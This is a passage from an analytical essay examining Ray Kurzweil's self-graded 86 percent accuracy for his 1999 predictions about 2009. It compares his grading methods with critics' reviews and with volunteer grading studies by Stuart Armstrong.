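# Ray Kurzweil's assessments of his own technology predictions

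## The 1999 predictions and Kurzweil's first count of them

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has published dated predictions about technology since 1990 and has graded them himself more than once. The grades people still quote are for *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which has a chapter on life in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and reported that 86 percent were correct or "essentially correct", his term for predictions he expected to come true a year or two late. The outside assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil* put his accuracy at no more than half.

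Kurzweil's standing as an inventor is independent of his predictions. He earned a degree in computer science and literature at MIT in 1970, received the National Medal of Technology in 1999 and entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2002, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil*. He invented the first optical scanner that could interpret any typeface, and used it in a reading machine for the blind. The science journalist John Rennie, who lists these achievements in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), also points out that Kurzweil's books, his speaking fees and Singularity University depend on the forecasts. Kurzweil co-founded the university, which then charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course.

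The Kurzweil forecasts that draw the most attention have not come due. He expects a computer to pass as human by 2029 and human and machine intelligence to merge by 2045, which he calls the singularity. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still held to those dates in September 2026. For now, readers can judge these forecasts only by how his earlier ones turned out, and his publisher encourages them to do so. The author biography in Simon & Schuster's *Ray Kurzweil* lists a "36-year track record of accurate predictions" before his inventions.

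### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil recalls that around 1980 he concluded that most inventions fail because they arrive too early or too late. He began to collect measurements of technology so that he could forecast what the world would be like when he finished a project, and design for it. The measurements followed smoother curves than he had expected, and he named the pattern the law of accelerating returns.

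*The Age of Spiritual Machines* states Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns in general terms: "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up". Order here means information that fits a purpose, and time speeding up means that the gaps between important events get shorter. Kurzweil argues from biology that an evolutionary process keeps a record of what has worked and builds on it, so its improvements multiply. He sees technology as a continuation of evolution and concludes that it accelerates too. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. In his account, any single method eventually reaches its limits and another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components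 on a chip, describes the fifth such method in computing.

Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. He found that this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. A number that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years. Over a decade, it grows by a factor of about 1,000 if *T* is one year, about 100 if it is eighteen months, and about 10 if it is three years.

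Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. A $1,000 device would match the computational ability of a human brain by 2019 and that of a thousand brains by 2029, an increase equivalent to ten doublings at one a year. The brain comparisons depend on an estimate of how much a brain computes, but checking the 2009 forecast takes little more than a price list and a benchmark.

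Kurzweil has expressed the most confidence in these predictions. Kurzweil (2006) offered to predict the cost of a unit of computing in 2010, or of reading one base pair of DNA in 2012, and thought his figure would likely be correct. In the 2010 essay, he calls his exponential graphs perhaps his most important predictions. He also says there that he cannot use the law to predict some things, such as which company, project or technical standard will win in the marketplace.

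Most of the predictions Kurzweil graded in 2010 instead describe how people would live in 2009, under headings that include education, disabilities, the arts, warfare and philosophy. Cheap computing changes a classroom or a phone call only after somebody writes software that works and turns it into a product at a tolerable price, and people come to prefer it to what they already use. The law of accelerating returns gives no figures for any of these steps.

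Some early evidence suggests that the predictions tended to fail at the extra steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disappointment in the Future*, reposted a list of the book's predictions for 2009, compiled by a member of the online forum ImmInst, and his readers began scoring it in the comments. One of them gave Kurzweil 6 out of 7 on purely technical predictions and 5 out of 24 on those that also depended on what people would do. The recurring example was dictation. Kurzweil, whose own field was speech recognition, had expected people to create most text by speaking to a computer. Another commenter observed that extremely accurate dictation software was already on sale but few people wanted it, because a keyboard was more useful for most everyday purposes. Blog readers made these scores informally, with many half points and a year before the deadline, so the exact numbers deserve little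 weight, but the gap between them is large enough to take seriously.

### How he worded the predictions

The chapter on 2009 opens with "It is now 2009" and stays in the present tense: "Three-dimensional chips are commonly used", "Most portable computers do not have keyboards", and "People typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies". Human musicians "routinely jam with cybernetic musicians". The chapter gives a vivid picture of the world Kurzweil had in mind, but its predictions are hard to grade because words like "commonly" and "routinely" don't specify quantities. The book's other forecast chapters cover 2019, 2029 and 2099, so there are no intermediate dates to show how much leeway he intended in the timing.

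In 2002 Kurzweil and the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, by 2029. Kurzweil reports that they negotiated elaborate rules for running the test. Such rules are a resolution criterion, meaning a test fixed in advance that settles whether a prediction came true. The 2009 chapter has no such criteria. One would hardly expect them in a popular book, but without them Kurzweil had to decide a good deal himself when he graded his own predictions.

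Kurzweil decides what counts as one prediction. He writes in the book that individuals primarily use portable computers, which have become much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of ten years before. He counts this sentence as two predictions and marks both correct. In the next sentence he makes a safe claim, that personal computers come in a wide range of sizes and shapes, and a riskier one, that they are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry. He counts both claims as one prediction and marks it correct.

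Such choices can change a score substantially. Suppose one sentence contains two true claims and another contains one true claim and one false one. A grader who counts sentences and requires every claim in them to be true gets one out of two. A grader who counts claims gets three out of four, and one who counts sentences but tolerates an occasional false claim gets two out of two.

Careful wording reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of AI progress, which they had deliberately filled with concrete, falsifiable predictions. When they averaged over categories of prediction, progress had run at 58 to 66 percent of the forecast pace. When they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent. They published both results and said which they thought was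 the better indicator.

The grader also decides what the words meant. One reader of Yudkowsky's post counted 9 of 31 predictions as right under "a generous interpretation of terms" and 2 under a stricter one. The word "computer" caused much of the difficulty. One commenter held that a device he could not do his homework on was probably not a personal computer. Another noted that one could buy a reasonably priced phone more powerful than the desktop he had owned in 1999. Kurzweil argues that iPods and smartphones are personal computers, and that the labels shops use today should not determine the meaning of a sentence from the 1990s. That seems reasonable, but he also counts an iPod in a jacket pocket as a computer "embedded in clothing", which this argument does not settle.

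Kurzweil uses different kinds of evidence for different predictions. To show that people mainly used portable computers, he cites worldwide sales, in which laptops passed desktops in late 2008 by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. For computers in clothing, he relies more on examples, such as a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole and a jacket with music controls in the sleeve, though he also cites a research firm's estimate that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009. Examples show that a product exists but not that it is common, and the predictions in the book often included the word "commonly".

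The phrase "It is now 2009" suggests that the predictions describe a single year. Kurzweil maintains that he specified them by decade, so a miss of a year or two leaves them essentially correct. The spacing of the chapters gives him some support, because a device that went on sale in 2011 would fit the chapter for 2009 much better than the one for 2019. But the spacing doesn't justify an allowance of two years rather than one or five, and he gave his figure when he already knew which predictions were running late.

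A commenter in *Disappointment in the Future* wrote that scoring forecasts properly requires a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items for comparison. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70 percent chance and seven happen, he has judged his own uncertainty well. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, and without someone else's forecast from 1999, nobody can say how many of his correct predictions any well-informed person would have made.

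### The exchange of January 2010

In January 2010, Michael Anissimov suggested on his futurist blog, Accelerating Future, that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had turned out wrong. Rennie, who describes the exchange in IEEE Spectrum, thought Anissimov admired Kurzweil but wanted futurists to be accountable for their statements. Anissimov wrote, "So far, I haven't seen Kurzweil straight-up admit that he was wrong", and thought Kurzweil would benefit from admitting mistakes on some of the points.

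Kurzweil answered with a note. He was all for holding futurists accountable, he wrote, provided that reviewers avoided "selection bias and myopic interpretations". The book had contained 108 predictions for 2009, and it was wrong to single out seven. He then gave totals for the whole set, which IEEE Spectrum printed:

| Kurzweil's grade, January 2010 | Predictions | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct by the end of 2009 | 89 | 82.4% |
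| Essentially correct (true within a few years) | 13 | 12.0% |
| Partially correct | 3 | 2.8% |
| About ten years off | 2 | 1.9% |
| Just wrong | 1 | 0.9% |

The top two rows add up to 102 of the 108 predictions, or 94 percent. Kurzweil called only one prediction wrong, and added that it "was tongue in cheek anyway".

Kurzweil's objection about selection was fair, because a list of failures is little evidence of a success rate. If all seven of Anissimov's items had been wrong and everything else in the book right, Kurzweil would still have scored 101 out of 108, which is also about 94 percent. But his own totals could not show that his record was good, because he had not supplied the grades behind them. Later in 2010, Rennie still could not tell how Kurzweil had graded his predictions of self-driving cars on intelligent highways or a sharp fall in cancer.

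Kurzweil also defended individual items on Anissimov's list, including the prediction about displays built into eyeglasses. He replied that some such systems existed and that he had never predicted they would be common. The prediction's wording, at least as given in the ImmInst list, supports him, because the phrase "are also used" would be true even with a modest number of users.

His defence of the prediction about three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, is harder to accept, because he did write "commonly used" in the book. In January he claimed that "many if not most" semiconductors then in production were three-dimensional. In the October essay he narrowed the claim to chips for image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices, and cited analysts who expected one important type of stacked chip to reach 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015.

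Kurzweil also predicted that translating telephones, which would let English and Japanese speakers hear each other in their own languages, would be "commonly used" by 2009. He pointed to smartphone apps that had appeared at the end of that year, and acknowledged that how common their use was could be debated. In his October essay, he conceded that no such product had been on the market as late as June 2009. A few months on sale does not make a product "commonly used" in the ordinary sense, so "essentially correct" would have been the easier grade to defend.

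Anissimov could not argue the point much further without seeing how Kurzweil had graded the other hundred or so predictions. Kurzweil told him that he was already writing an analysis of each prediction, that it would be available soon, and that he would send Anissimov a copy.

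## The October 2010 review: its grades, its totals and how they were reached

The analysis that Kurzweil had promised Anissimov is 146 pages long. Kurzweil quotes each prediction, gives it one of four grades and discusses his evidence, usually with links to news reports, statistics and company websites. By his totals, 115 of the 147 predictions were correct (78 percent), 12 were essentially correct (8 percent), 17 were partially correct (12 percent) and 3 were wrong (2 percent). The 86 percent combines the top two grades, which cover 127 predictions.

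He sorted the predictions under ten headings but gave no subtotals. Counting the grades heading by heading confirms his arithmetic:

| Heading | Correct | Essentially correct | Partially correct | Wrong | In the top two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 19 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| Education | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| Disabilities | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 of 10 (90%) |
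| Communication | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Business and economics | 12 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Politics and society | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| The arts | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Warfare | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Health and medicine | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Philosophy | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| All | 115 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 127 of 147 (86%) |

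Kurzweil's predictions about computers, the subject closest to the law of accelerating returns, score slightly below his average, while his philosophy predictions have a perfect score. The four philosophy predictions are about what people believe and discuss, and are easy to confirm. To support his claim that the apparent intelligence of computers had "spurred an interest in philosophy", Kurzweil cites, among other things, an article on the Turing test that an encyclopedia of philosophy added in 2003.

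In January he had put 102 of 108 predictions, or 94 percent, in the top two grades. The review, in which he went through the predictions one by one, has 39 more. It has 26 more correct grades, one fewer essentially correct, 14 more partially correct and still three outright failures. Kurzweil doesn't mention the January count in the review or explain why the total rose and the percentage fell. The book had not changed in between, so he must have divided its text more finely or included passages he had left out before. The lower score makes it less likely that he recounted to look better.

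### What the grades meant

Kurzweil graded a prediction "correct" if it was "entirely correct" by the end of 2009. He explains "essentially correct" through his bet with Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film he was about to release, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would then win the bet and the money would go to Kapor's chosen foundation. But he thinks Kapor is implying that such a machine is centuries away, if it is possible at all, so he argues that a pass in 2033 would show that his own vision of the future was essentially correct. He says the same of the 12 late predictions for 2009, which he thought likely to come true "in the next year or couple of years".

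This is a sensible way to judge two people who disagree by centuries, but it works less well for most of the predictions for 2009. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that students would typically own a thin tablet weighing less than a pound. A sceptic in 1999 might have guessed that this would happen in 2015, in which case a delay of a few years would be most of their disagreement.

The allowance for lateness also varies. Ramona is four years late, but Kurzweil allows the 12 predictions a year or two. In the same document he grades ten predictions for 2010 from his later book *The Singularity Is Near*. These are not among the 147, and he accepts any that come true by 2013.

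Several of the 12 grades are themselves forecasts. Kurzweil wrote that schools' reliance on teaching software was "still a few years off", but he counted the prediction as a success because he expected it to come true. Other uses of the grade have no obvious connection with lateness. He marked his prediction that humans would be "generally far removed from the scene of battle" as essentially correct without suggesting when it would become fully so, and the grade there seems to mean "roughly true".

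Kurzweil does not define "partially correct". He mostly uses it for technologies that existed but had not become common, and he can be generous with it. For example, he predicted that music generated from the listener's own brainwaves would be a popular genre. He reports that the technology was never commercialized and that a company that had developed it, on whose board he had sat, was inactive. He still graded the prediction partially correct, citing some tests and a few relaxation devices that were "not yet popular".

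He called the remaining three predictions wrong. The first was that people would create most text by speaking, which he thought could plausibly happen within another ten years. The second was that intelligent roads would guide cars on long journeys while drivers sat back, which he thought was about ten years off. The third was that a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line" would pass a trillion dollars in market value. He meant Microsoft, then worth about a quarter of that. He joked that PetroChina, which briefly reached a trillion dollars in 2007, is also west of the Mississippi if one travels far enough, but he didn't count it because he had meant only American companies.

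### Some of the evidence

Kurzweil wrote the review partly as a reply to critics, and repeats his January complaint about selection bias. One commentator had listed three accurate predictions and five "false" ones and left out nearly all the rest of the 127 that Kurzweil counts as successes. The complaint does not address whether the evidence for a particular prediction supports its grade, and the quality of that evidence varies widely.

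Some of the grades are clearly justified. Kurzweil predicted that computers would "routinely include wireless technology" to connect to a worldwide network. By 2009 virtually all new laptops had Wi-Fi, and smartphones could go online through mobile networks. He was also close in predicting a $1,000 computer that performs a trillion calculations per second. A graphics card with a peak speed of 0.9 trillion cost about $500, which left $500 for the rest of the computer. Ordinary programs rarely reach a card's peak speed, but anyone can at least check the price and the speed.

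Kurzweil often reminds readers how different the 1990s were, and critics who forget this will underrate him. The difference matters more for some predictions than for others. He recalls that there were very few mobile phones in the world when he predicted that telephone communication would be primarily wireless. In the same discussion, he reports that mobile users had overtaken landline users in the United States by 2000, the year after the book came out.

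Kurzweil's evidence for personal computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" is weaker than it first appears. He cites a VDC Research estimate of 500 million wearable processors. More than a hundred pages later, when grading a similar prediction for 2010, he adds that about 25 million of those, or 5 percent, were embedded in clothing. He also cites a line of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets, but pockets are not evidence that computers were embedded in clothing. He argues that he never said all computers would be worn this way, only that it would be common, which is a fair reading of the prediction.

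Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would match his estimate of the hardware capacity of the human brain, 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second. IBM's Roadrunner could sustain a little more than one petaflop. He graded the prediction essentially correct because IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine, Sequoia, which was due to begin operating in 2012. A critic had called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Both men have a point, because exponential growth can make up a large shortfall in speed within a few years. If speed doubles every year, a factor of 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, years. Sequoia would arrive two to three years after the deadline, at or just past the limit of the allowance.

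The grade for the next prediction on his list is harder to follow. Kurzweil had written that people would harvest idle computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers "with human brain hardware capacity". He marked this one correct, although the largest such project, Folding@home, missed the same threshold, running at 3.9 petaflops, about a fifth of his figure for the brain. He also mentions an analyst's guess that Google had 20 to 100 petaflops, but Google's servers were not idle machines borrowed from the public.

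Another prediction was that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, most of them in appliances and built-in communication systems. VDC Research put the average at about 30 per home, not including cars. Kurzweil added about three dozen for a car and concluded that the total for many homes "does indeed approximate 100". He graded the prediction essentially correct and noted that the numbers were rising rapidly. His figures add up to about 66 for a home with one car. A second car would bring the total to about 100, but most of the computers would then be in the cars, not in appliances and communication systems as predicted.

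Kurzweil also predicted that people would conduct at least half of all transactions online, and graded this correct. He gives no estimate of the actual share. Instead he points to finance, where banks and brokers trade electronically, automated programs break orders into tiny pieces, and the main currency markets turned over $3.2 trillion a day in 2007. If each of those trades counts as a transaction, the prediction may well be true. But the dollar figure doesn't show how many transactions there were, since a million-dollar currency trade counts as one, just as the sale of a newspaper does. A reader in 1999 would probably have thought of shopping, the subject of several neighbouring predictions. With Microsoft, Kurzweil rejected a literal reading that would have saved his prediction, because he had not meant it. He does not say whether he had currency trading in mind when he made this one.

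The most surprising "correct" is probably for the economy. Kurzweil had predicted that, "despite occasional corrections", the ten years to 2009 would bring "continuous economic expansion and prosperity". He prints a table of inflation-adjusted American output, which grew by about a fifth over the decade and fell only in 2009. The same table shows that output per person fell in both 2008 and 2009 and ended the decade below its 2005 level. Kurzweil argues that such statistics miss most of the improvement in products, since the memory and processing power of a 2009 iPhone would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 1999. The argument is partly fair, but it would make almost any decade of technical progress a decade of expansion. "Partially correct" would have been a safer grade, because the phrase "occasional corrections" allows for a recession but does less to justify "continuous".

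### How consistently he applied the grades

The 2009 chapter repeats some predictions, and Kurzweil did not always grade the repeats the same way. Under computers, he gave "partially correct" to the claim that people create most text with dictation software, but under education he gave "wrong" to the claim that they create most text by speaking. The computer version also includes the claim that dictation software is more accurate than human transcriptionists, which might explain the higher grade, but he does not give that as his reason.

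Kurzweil graded his speech translation prediction "essentially correct" under communication. Under disabilities, he had predicted that machines that transcribe speech for deaf people would also translate it, so hearing people would commonly use them too. He graded this correct, citing Jibbigo, a translation app he also cites under communication. Similarly, he graded as correct his prediction that digital books, albums and films "typically do not have a physical object associated with them". But he graded his prediction that most purchases of such things involve no physical object only essentially correct, because this "was not quite realized in 2009".

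None of these discrepancies affects the 86 percent, because it excludes both dictation grades and includes both grades in each of the other pairs. They would slightly change the 78 percent that he calls entirely correct. The 86 percent depends on which predictions are graded correct rather than partially correct, and moving one prediction between those grades changes it by about 0.7 of a percentage point.

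Kurzweil varied in how widely a technology had to be used before he graded a prediction correct. He often defended a prediction by its exact wording. For example, he noted that he had said computer databases would hold lifetime patient records, not that this would be common. But he was less strict about wording when he had written "routinely" or something stronger. He did grade his prediction of transcription machines for the deaf only partially correct, because their use was not yet common. Yet he graded it correct that telephone calls "routinely" included high-resolution video, while conceding that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer video calls, though people could make them from a computer with Skype. He also graded it correct that computers routinely had cameras and could recognize their owners' faces, though he said face recognition was "not widely used yet". And he held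 that unmanned aircraft already dominated warfare, while writing that they would "soon" outnumber manned ones.

Kurzweil also changes what he counts as a portable computer. He cites sales of laptops, which have keyboards, as evidence that people mainly used portable computers, but he counts music players, cameras, phones and game players to show that most portable computers had no keyboard. He says the full passage makes clear that he meant devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions, but that definition would exclude most cameras and music players of the time.

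Kurzweil counted parts of some sentences as separate predictions, which could also affect the total. One of the 147 predictions reads, in full, "…which also serves as her phone". In another sentence of the book, he predicted that virtually all communication would be digital and encrypted, "with keys available to government authorities". He graded the part about encryption partially correct and the part about keys correct, so the part about keys counts towards the 86 percent. If he had graded the sentence as a single prediction, it would presumably have been partially correct and would not have counted. Part of his evidence on keys is that India was demanding them from the maker of the BlackBerry, which suggests that the Indian government did not have them.

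He also counts some things several times. Three predictions he marked correct depend on virtual reality still lacking a satisfactory sense of touch. They concern virtual environments in general, digital entertainment, and why virtual sex had stayed out of the mainstream.

The grades are supposed to describe the world at the end of 2009, but much of the evidence is from 2010. Kurzweil cites Kinect, a Microsoft game controller that went on sale in 2010, for three predictions that he marked correct. His evidence for video calls includes Apple's FaceTime, introduced in June 2010, and his evidence for machines that help paraplegic people walk includes an exoskeleton unveiled that October. These products often only supplement older examples, but readers have to work out which examples existed by the end of 2009.

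The document's October 2010 date is also unreliable, because Kurzweil gives the level of the Dow Jones index on 16 December and describes a memory chip that Samsung announced that month. In another copy of the opening, Kurzweil calls a comprehensive exercise of this kind "reasonably unique", a remark missing from the PDF. He evidently kept revising the text, and because he does not mark the changes, readers cannot tell from the document whether he also changed any grades.

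Much of Kurzweil's evidence comes from his own companies. He cites their reading machines and software for six of the ten predictions about disabilities. One of these was that blind people would have palm-sized devices that read books and signs aloud. His only evidence for it is the K-NFB Reader Mobile, which his company brought to market in 2008. The device does what he predicted, and the grade is right. But he was in a position to make the prediction come true, so its success is better evidence of his skill as an inventor than of his ability to foresee what other people would do.

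Elsewhere Kurzweil cites his own experience, which was not typical. He had predicted that virtual environments "with full visual realism" would replace the online chat rooms of the 1990s. He cites video calls, the virtual world Second Life and Teleportec, a system that makes him appear to stand behind a podium at a distant venue. He says he is the only speaker in the world with a Teleportec system in his personal office.

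## What critics and outside graders found, 2010 to 2022

John Rennie wrote his article for IEEE Spectrum before he could see the review. His sharpest example comes from a talk in February 2005, in which Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." Kurzweil said they would be small enough to embed in clothing, and images would go straight to the retina. Taken literally, the prediction was false. Rennie supposed that Kurzweil would defend it by pointing to smartphones and tablets, which had taken over many of a desktop computer's tasks. But BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002, and Microsoft had released versions of Windows for pocket and tablet computers by 2001, so on that looser reading the prediction had already come true when Kurzweil made it.

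The argument applies to many of the 147 predictions, though the talk is not one of them. A vague prediction can often be read either as a bold claim that is false or as an unremarkable one that is true. A grader who accepts the unremarkable reading shouldn't give the forecaster credit for boldness.

Kurzweil objected to the article, especially to the word "foolproof", which Rennie had never used. The magazine admitted on 30 December 2010 that an editor had inserted it after Rennie checked the text. Kurzweil had reason to be annoyed, but the mistake doesn't affect the 2005 example.

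Rennie also found a passage in the 1999 book that is hard to grade. In the main text, Kurzweil suggests only that angiogenesis inhibitors, drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply, would help to reduce cancer. Elsewhere, a fictional woman from the future tells him that he understated it and that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he wasn't willing to make that prediction, so readers get the bold claim without Kurzweil having to answer for it.

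Rennie is less convincing on originality. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with predicting in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of libraries and databases. Rennie answers that France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981, and that by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and chat with strangers. But his source for that figure, a 1987 newspaper article, also reported that the vision of an electronic society had "proved illusory" in the United States. So Americans in 1990 had some reason to doubt that online life would catch on, and Kurzweil deserves some credit for expecting it.

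### Knapp's critique and Kurzweil's reply

In a March 2012 Forbes article, Alex Knapp reviewed Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and judged most of them wrong. Kurzweil had written that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion, and that falling prices would spread from computers to other goods. Knapp called this prediction "wrong in every way". He wrote that the technology bubble had burst soon afterwards, that a decade of stagnation had followed, and that better computing had arguably made possible the financial instruments behind the 2008 crash. The New Atlantis chose this as its favourite of Knapp's comments.

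Knapp's criticism is too harsh, at least about growth. The figures in Kurzweil's review show that output still grew over the decade, though slowly. Knapp would have done better to question Kurzweil's claim about falling prices outside computing, which is more specific and which anyone could check against a consumer price index.

Kurzweil replied on Knapp's blog on 21 March. He cited a detailed report, which he had written himself, that found 127 of 147 predictions correct, and added that even the ones it counted as wrong "were not all wrong". The New Atlantis credited him with a few good points but noted that he had not mentioned who wrote the report.

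The omission matters because it can mislead even careful readers. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) write that Kurzweil "commissioned" the investigations that produced both totals, and cite his Forbes reply for the second. They treat commissioned assessments as self-assessments, so the mistake doesn't affect their conclusions. Someone who saw the 86 percent figure in a magazine would have had less reason to be suspicious of it.

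### The volunteers' grades

Stuart Armstrong, the first author of that paper and then a researcher at Oxford, was not satisfied with the accuracy ratings he found online, so he began with a small trial of his own. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter, drew ten at random, and judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. If Kurzweil had been right 86 percent of the time by Armstrong's standards, a sample of nine classifiable predictions would include five or fewer correct ones only about once in forty tries. Bad luck in the draw is therefore unlikely, and a difference in standards explains the result much better.

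Two of the ten predictions can be compared with Kurzweil's own grades. Both men accepted that blind people had pocket-sized machines that read print aloud, though Armstrong noted that these could not read most signs and displays. But Armstrong marked as false the version of the dictation prediction that Kurzweil had graded "partially correct". Armstrong noticed that Kurzweil had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. He thought Kurzweil might have done this deliberately, been influenced by hindsight, or meant something other than what he wrote, but saw no way to tell which.

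Readers who graded the same ten predictions gave Kurzweil lower scores. One gave him four out of ten. Another, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, gave him one or two.

For the full study, which he published in January 2013, Armstrong divided the chapter into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on Reddit's futurology page. Eighteen people offered and nine delivered. Each got the statements in a different random order and worked down the list for as long as they liked. They used a five-point scale, and Armstrong's instructions settled in advance several questions that Kurzweil had settled as he went along:

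- A statement counted as true if it had come true by the end of 2011, two years late.
- Graders had to decide what words like "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity.
- They were to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, and not to mark it down for being trivial.

The nine volunteers gave 531 grades, which Armstrong and colleagues report in full:

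| Grade | Times given | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

The top two rows make up 43 percent of the grades (the paper gives 42), and the bottom two make up 46 percent. Excluding undecided grades, the true side has 48 percent. Since the volunteers allowed about as much lateness as Kurzweil did, dates can explain little of the gap between their 43 percent and his 86. Ambiguity in the predictions probably explains more, because Kurzweil usually gave himself the benefit of the doubt and Armstrong had told his graders not to give it.

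A second group of about five people also graded the predictions on Youtopia, a site where people earn points for good works, and was harsher. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 30 percent of its grades were true or weakly true and 57 percent were false or weakly false. This result deserves less weight because participants could choose which statements to grade, and picking the ones that looked easiest to settle may have produced an unusual selection.

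The main study also has weaknesses. Its nine volunteers gave 531 grades, or about three per statement. One of them, Olivia Schaefer, graded the whole list of 172 statements, while the other eight averaged 45 each. Armstrong checked whether the busiest graders had skewed the result by averaging over people instead of grades, and the shares moved by only about a percentage point. This suggests the totals are sound, but it doesn't show that the graders agreed on individual statements, because two graders can each mark half the list true and disagree about which half. Armstrong published no measure of that agreement. One reader of the raw data thought the nine disagreed with one another more than the Youtopia graders did.

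The volunteers also knew whose predictions they were grading, and they may have been unaware of some products. The second possibility is the best argument Kurzweil could make against the study, as a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out. One reader who tried grading Armstrong's first ten predictions was about to mark one false when he saw from a news story Armstrong had linked that the technology existed. The commenter proposed showing graders Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many changed their minds. This experiment would be easy and useful, though less so where the dispute is over how common a product has to be.

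Armstrong and colleagues called Kurzweil's score of 42 percent "impressive" because many of the statements were quite specific and he had made them ten years ahead. They also thought his self-assessment was so far from the volunteers' grades that he could not be making good use of feedback. They advised paying more attention to his model, in which exponential trends in computing continue, than to his personal judgement.

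They had separately tested Kurzweil's model, the law of accelerating returns, by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. It does badly as a general law of evolution and technology, because a meteor could have delayed complex life by millions of years and a worse Black Death could have delayed the industrial revolution. It does much better when restricted to computing in recent decades, since it is hard to imagine a technological civilization surviving those decades without a similar exponential improvement.

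The paper claims that the volunteers' grades support the model, but this is less clear. Most of the statements concern what people would do with computers, and the paper does not separate those from the statements about hardware. So a score of 42 percent could come from a good model of hardware and poor judgement about people, or from middling performance on both. The informal tally on Yudkowsky's blog in 2008 supported the first explanation, but it was only one reader's count.

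### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's chapter about 2019. He divided it into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned 3,078 grades. Twenty-four volunteers graded every statement, so the data are much better than those from the first exercise. Kurzweil did much worse this time. About half the grades were "false" and another 15 percent "weakly false", while "true" and "weakly true" got 12 percent each.

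This time Armstrong also measured how much the graders agreed, using the standard deviation of their marks for each statement. It is 0 if they all give the same mark and 2 if they split evenly between the two ends of the scale. The average over the 105 statements was 0.97, which is moderate agreement. The graders were unanimous on five statements, all of which they marked false. Most of these were about virtual reality, including one that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The statement they rated most accurate was that the existence of a human underclass would remain an issue.

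These figures are shares of grades, not of predictions. If one averages the grades for each statement and rounds to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 statements come out as "true", or 3 percent instead of 12. Averaging pulls every statement on which people disagree towards the middle of the scale, which is a reason not to treat the lower figure as the real one, as some have. It also lowers the share graded "false", to 30 percent (32 statements average 4.5 or more, where 5 means "false"), but the predictions for 2019 did poorly by either method.

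Kurzweil's 86 percent covers only his predictions for 2009, so the later result doesn't contradict it, but it is evidence against using that figure as a guide to his longer forecasts. Some of Armstrong's readers suggested that Kurzweil gets the direction right and the speed wrong, in which case the 2019 chapter might describe 2029 or 2039 quite well. This may be true of some predictions. But Kurzweil gave dates, and if they are ignored, any prediction that hasn't come true can be defended indefinitely as merely late.

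### The score of 7 percent

The lowest score in wide circulation, 7 percent, comes from a long 2022 essay on the records of well-known futurists. The essayist was responding to Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis had written that 86 percent of the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's" had come true, a rate he called "stunning". In fact, all 147 came from one book and concerned one year. Diamandis cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so the essayist graded that list as it had stood at the time.

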